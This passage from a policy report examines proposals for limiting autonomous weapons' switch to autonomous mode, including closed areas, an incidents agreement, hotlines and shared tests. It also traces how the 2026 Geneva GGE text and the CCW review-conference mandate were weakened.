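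Horowitz and Scharre would close areas only to autonomous systems. That rule is harder to check than a ban on all armed drones, because an observer who sees a drone inside the area cannot tell whether a pilot is choosing its targets. But the broader ban would also keep out the remotely controlled drones that both sides may want for patrols.

How much warning a closed area gives depends on the speed and range of the weapon. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second crosses a 50-kilometre strip in 50 seconds, and ships can fire from well outside it. A closed area would work best against slow drones and over land borders, and much less well in a crowded sea.

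Countries could also abuse the choice of area. A country with many sailors and few drones might propose closing the waters where its rival relies on drones. A government that asked to protect the waters where its missile submarines hide would reveal where to look for them.

### An incidents agreement for machines

By the early 1970s, American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other and sometimes colliding. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. It did not limit the number or type of ships. The two navies agreed on signals, promised three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea, and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

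Horowitz and Scharre want a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might specify how an uncrewed boat should behave when it meets a foreign warship, and how its owner should explain the encounter afterwards. Such rules would let a captain distinguish normal behaviour from the start of an attack. The agreement could also restrict switching, for instance by barring each side from putting weapons into fully autonomous operation within ten kilometres of the other's ships.

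The naval agreement is an encouraging precedent because it survived many years of poor relations between Washington and Moscow without inspectors. But two features that helped it may be missing for autonomous weapons. A switch to autonomous operation isn't visible the way a gun pointed at a ship is. Sailors on both sides also had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, whereas a government that loses an uncrewed boat loses only money and may take more risks with it.

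An owner could also blame aggressive behaviour on a software fault. The annual meetings might make that excuse harder to repeat, especially if the owner had to explain the fault and how engineers had fixed it. But a full explanation might show the rival how to cause the fault again. Publishing exact rules of behaviour carries a similar risk. If an enemy knows that a boat will not react to ships more than five kilometres away, it can safely wait just beyond that distance.

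### Hotlines and the US-China dialogue

A hotline lets leaders or commanders ask each other what is happening. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. If an autonomous drone attacked because of a malfunction, a call could establish this before the other side retaliated.

A hotline would not help during the attack. If officials take ten minutes to get the right people on the line, a weapon that engages a target every five seconds can make 120 attacks in the meantime. The hotline is useful mainly between the first accident and the decision to respond, which humans may still make slowly.

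A hotline helps only if governments answer it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A caller can also abuse the line by describing a deliberate attack as an accident to gain a few hours.

The US and China now have a possible channel for such calls. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced that the two countries would set up a line for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Neither government appears to have said that the dialogue covers autonomous weapons or changes of mode. An "AI incident" could plausibly include a drone that attacked without orders, but the term might cover only civilian systems that are out of control.

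In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the United States and China have come to a bilateral commitment on autonomy in weapons, but it does not apply to conventional weapons and includes no means of verifying compliance.

### Shared tests

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states promote common norms for testing military AI. A rival who knows that a weapon has passed demanding tests has more reason to treat a strange manoeuvre as deliberate rather than accidental. Governments could agree on test methods without exchanging results that reveal how well a particular weapon performs.

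A common test could include the return to human control. Testers might jam a drone's link, order it to stop at a random moment, and time how long it takes to comply. Nobody appears to have proposed this as an international standard. Countries could compare the results, but publishing a figure of, say, four seconds would also reveal to an enemy how long a disrupted drone remains dangerous to its own side.

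The US *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for rigorous testing and for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It sets no time limit for disengaging or deactivating them. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by 2024, but China and Russia had not.

A military that trusts its weapons more because of better testing may leave them in autonomous mode for longer. Accidents per hour of operation would then fall, but the total number might not.

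### The text agreed in September 2026

Most of the Geneva talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a text that is not legally binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

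None of the published drafts or UN transcripts of the talks contains a minimum switching time. The group's definition still matters for switching. Before the group adopted it, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that it depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. His remarks appear in an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record.

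On that reading, a Phalanx in manual mode would seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets as soon as a sailor changes a setting. A remotely controlled drone without targeting software would not count until somebody converted it. Inspectors would not have to establish which mode a gun was in, but switching modes would have no legal significance of its own. The chair did not explain whether a drone is "capable" if its owner could install the software in half an hour.

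The group also argued about when a human's choice of targets puts a weapon outside the definition. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a Korean participant's account, reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", but the final text has "specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could count as a specific group, which would exempt a machine that selects its own targets.

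The chair's statement largely addresses this fear. Like the Pentagon's directive, it distinguishes a group of targets that the attackers have chosen from a category within which the machine chooses. Limiting a weapon to such a category would not exempt it. But the statement records what the group understood, and a state that disagrees could point out that the text itself is worded more loosely.

### What the group cut

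An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had several clauses that could have supported limits on switching. It would have had states ensure that weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" or can disable themselves, and limit how long and how often a weapon attacks autonomously, but it gave no figures. The next table tracks the clauses most directly relevant to switching.

| December 2025 draft | Relevance to switching | Position after September 2026 |
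|---|---|---|
| Rules apply to design, development and use | Could justify built-in locks or delays | Design and development removed |
| States review changes that significantly affect targeting | Would cover many conversions | Absent, according to France |
| A weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a human | Would stop it from extending its own autonomy | Absent, according to France |
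| Weapons can be deactivated in time, or disable themselves | Return to human control | Unclear |

A week after the text was agreed, France listed the elements missing from it at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human judgement and control, which may or may not have included deactivation. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the group also removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

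A day before the talks ended, the chair removed another clause, which in the December draft said that states should not manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing law. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

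The largest cuts came in a closed session, where American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian account of the same report, adds that the changes took about 15 hours and that each country brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post relied partly on three people familiar with the talks, and the US, Russia and the UN did not answer its questions.

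Even the word order changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which the US, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred. Egypt objected that a state might claim to comply by fitting a safety device, without anyone exercising judgement. OhmyNews reports that Ireland and Norway won an added sentence in response, under which humans must use judgement to decide what measures the law requires "regardless of how control is exercised", and must then carry them out. The added sentence could require a commander to limit a drone's area or operating time, but it leaves the choice to the commander.

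### Rules for use but not design

Most ways of slowing a weapon's switch to autonomous operation have to be built in before anyone uses the weapon. Examples are a timer on the autonomous mode, a sealed circuit or a recorder on the console. If an agreement regulates only use, a state can build and store a thousand drones that switch in one second, and it breaks no rule until it sends one into battle.

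Such limits are still possible despite the removal of "design and development". States could promise not to use a weapon unless it had a lock, which would in practice force engineers to fit one. The text also retains legal reviews of weapons. Many states already have to review new weapons during development because they are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, though the US and Türkiye are not. But reviewers assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and a fast switch is not unlawful in itself.

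The missing clause on modifications may matter more. A military that adds targeting software to an old drone has modified a weapon, and a duty to review such changes would at least have created a dated record. The US said in September that the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications, so the subject is still open. It is probably the best chance in the Geneva talks for a rule on conversion.

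There is less room for verification. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that nothing in it requires states to share source code or training data. Any future inspection scheme that involved reading software would have to overcome this objection. Türkiye also stated that references to control do not demand constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, so a ban on fully autonomous operation would face its opposition too.

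### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September text went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Supporters of a treaty arrived with some momentum. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The draft mandate before the conference provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) by 2028.

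A clear majority supported the draft early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how its wording weakened.

| Time | Task proposed for the group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
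| By 3.30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. The conference adopted the last version on 21 November. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by a group that works on international law, thinks the process gives Russia and the US a veto over any binding rule. Both descriptions are accurate, since the consensus rule already gave every member a veto before the conference. Supporters of a treaty failed to get a commitment to aim for one.

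### What the main parties want

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war, and that human control is important but each state should decide how to exercise it. A common switching-time threshold would conflict with that position.

The US also prefers national guidelines to binding rules, but it made more detailed proposals for future work. It wanted several years of talks, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, to clarify how existing law applies. It also suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information on how they implement the law. India wants a similar exchange of practice. A state could use either exchange to declare which of its weapons have an autonomous mode, without waiting for a treaty.

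The extent of the US role in weakening the November decision is less certain than Russia's. In *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Le Poidevin (2026) expected both countries to resist negotiations. Løvold writes that both gradually weakened the text, but the objections he describes from the final hours came from Russia.

Treaty supporters include Austria, Switzerland, South Africa and Panama, though Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. By September, 76 states backed negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (about 55%). Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for negotiations within one year (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). China's position is less clear because it supports developing new rules by consensus within the CCW but asked only for a mandate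 acceptable to everyone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the July draft strong enough to start negotiations but too weak to be a treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also calls the requirements for predictability and reliability essential, but the group deleted them a few weeks later.

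The ICRC's two proposals would limit what a weapon may attack rather than how fast it can switch, but they might still reduce the danger of a fast switch. If a drone's autonomous mode could recognise only warships, a crew that switched it on by mistake near a village would be much less likely to kill anyone there, though this limit would not reassure a rival navy.

Some campaigners now want to move the talks out of the CCW, as governments did to agree bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the US, Russia or China. South Africa supports a treaty but has warned against moving the talks, because the CCW includes the major military powers. A separate treaty could set rules for many states that own automatic guns or buy armed drones. It would do little to help an American and a Chinese captain in the same strait judge whether each other's weapons still needed a human order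 to fire.
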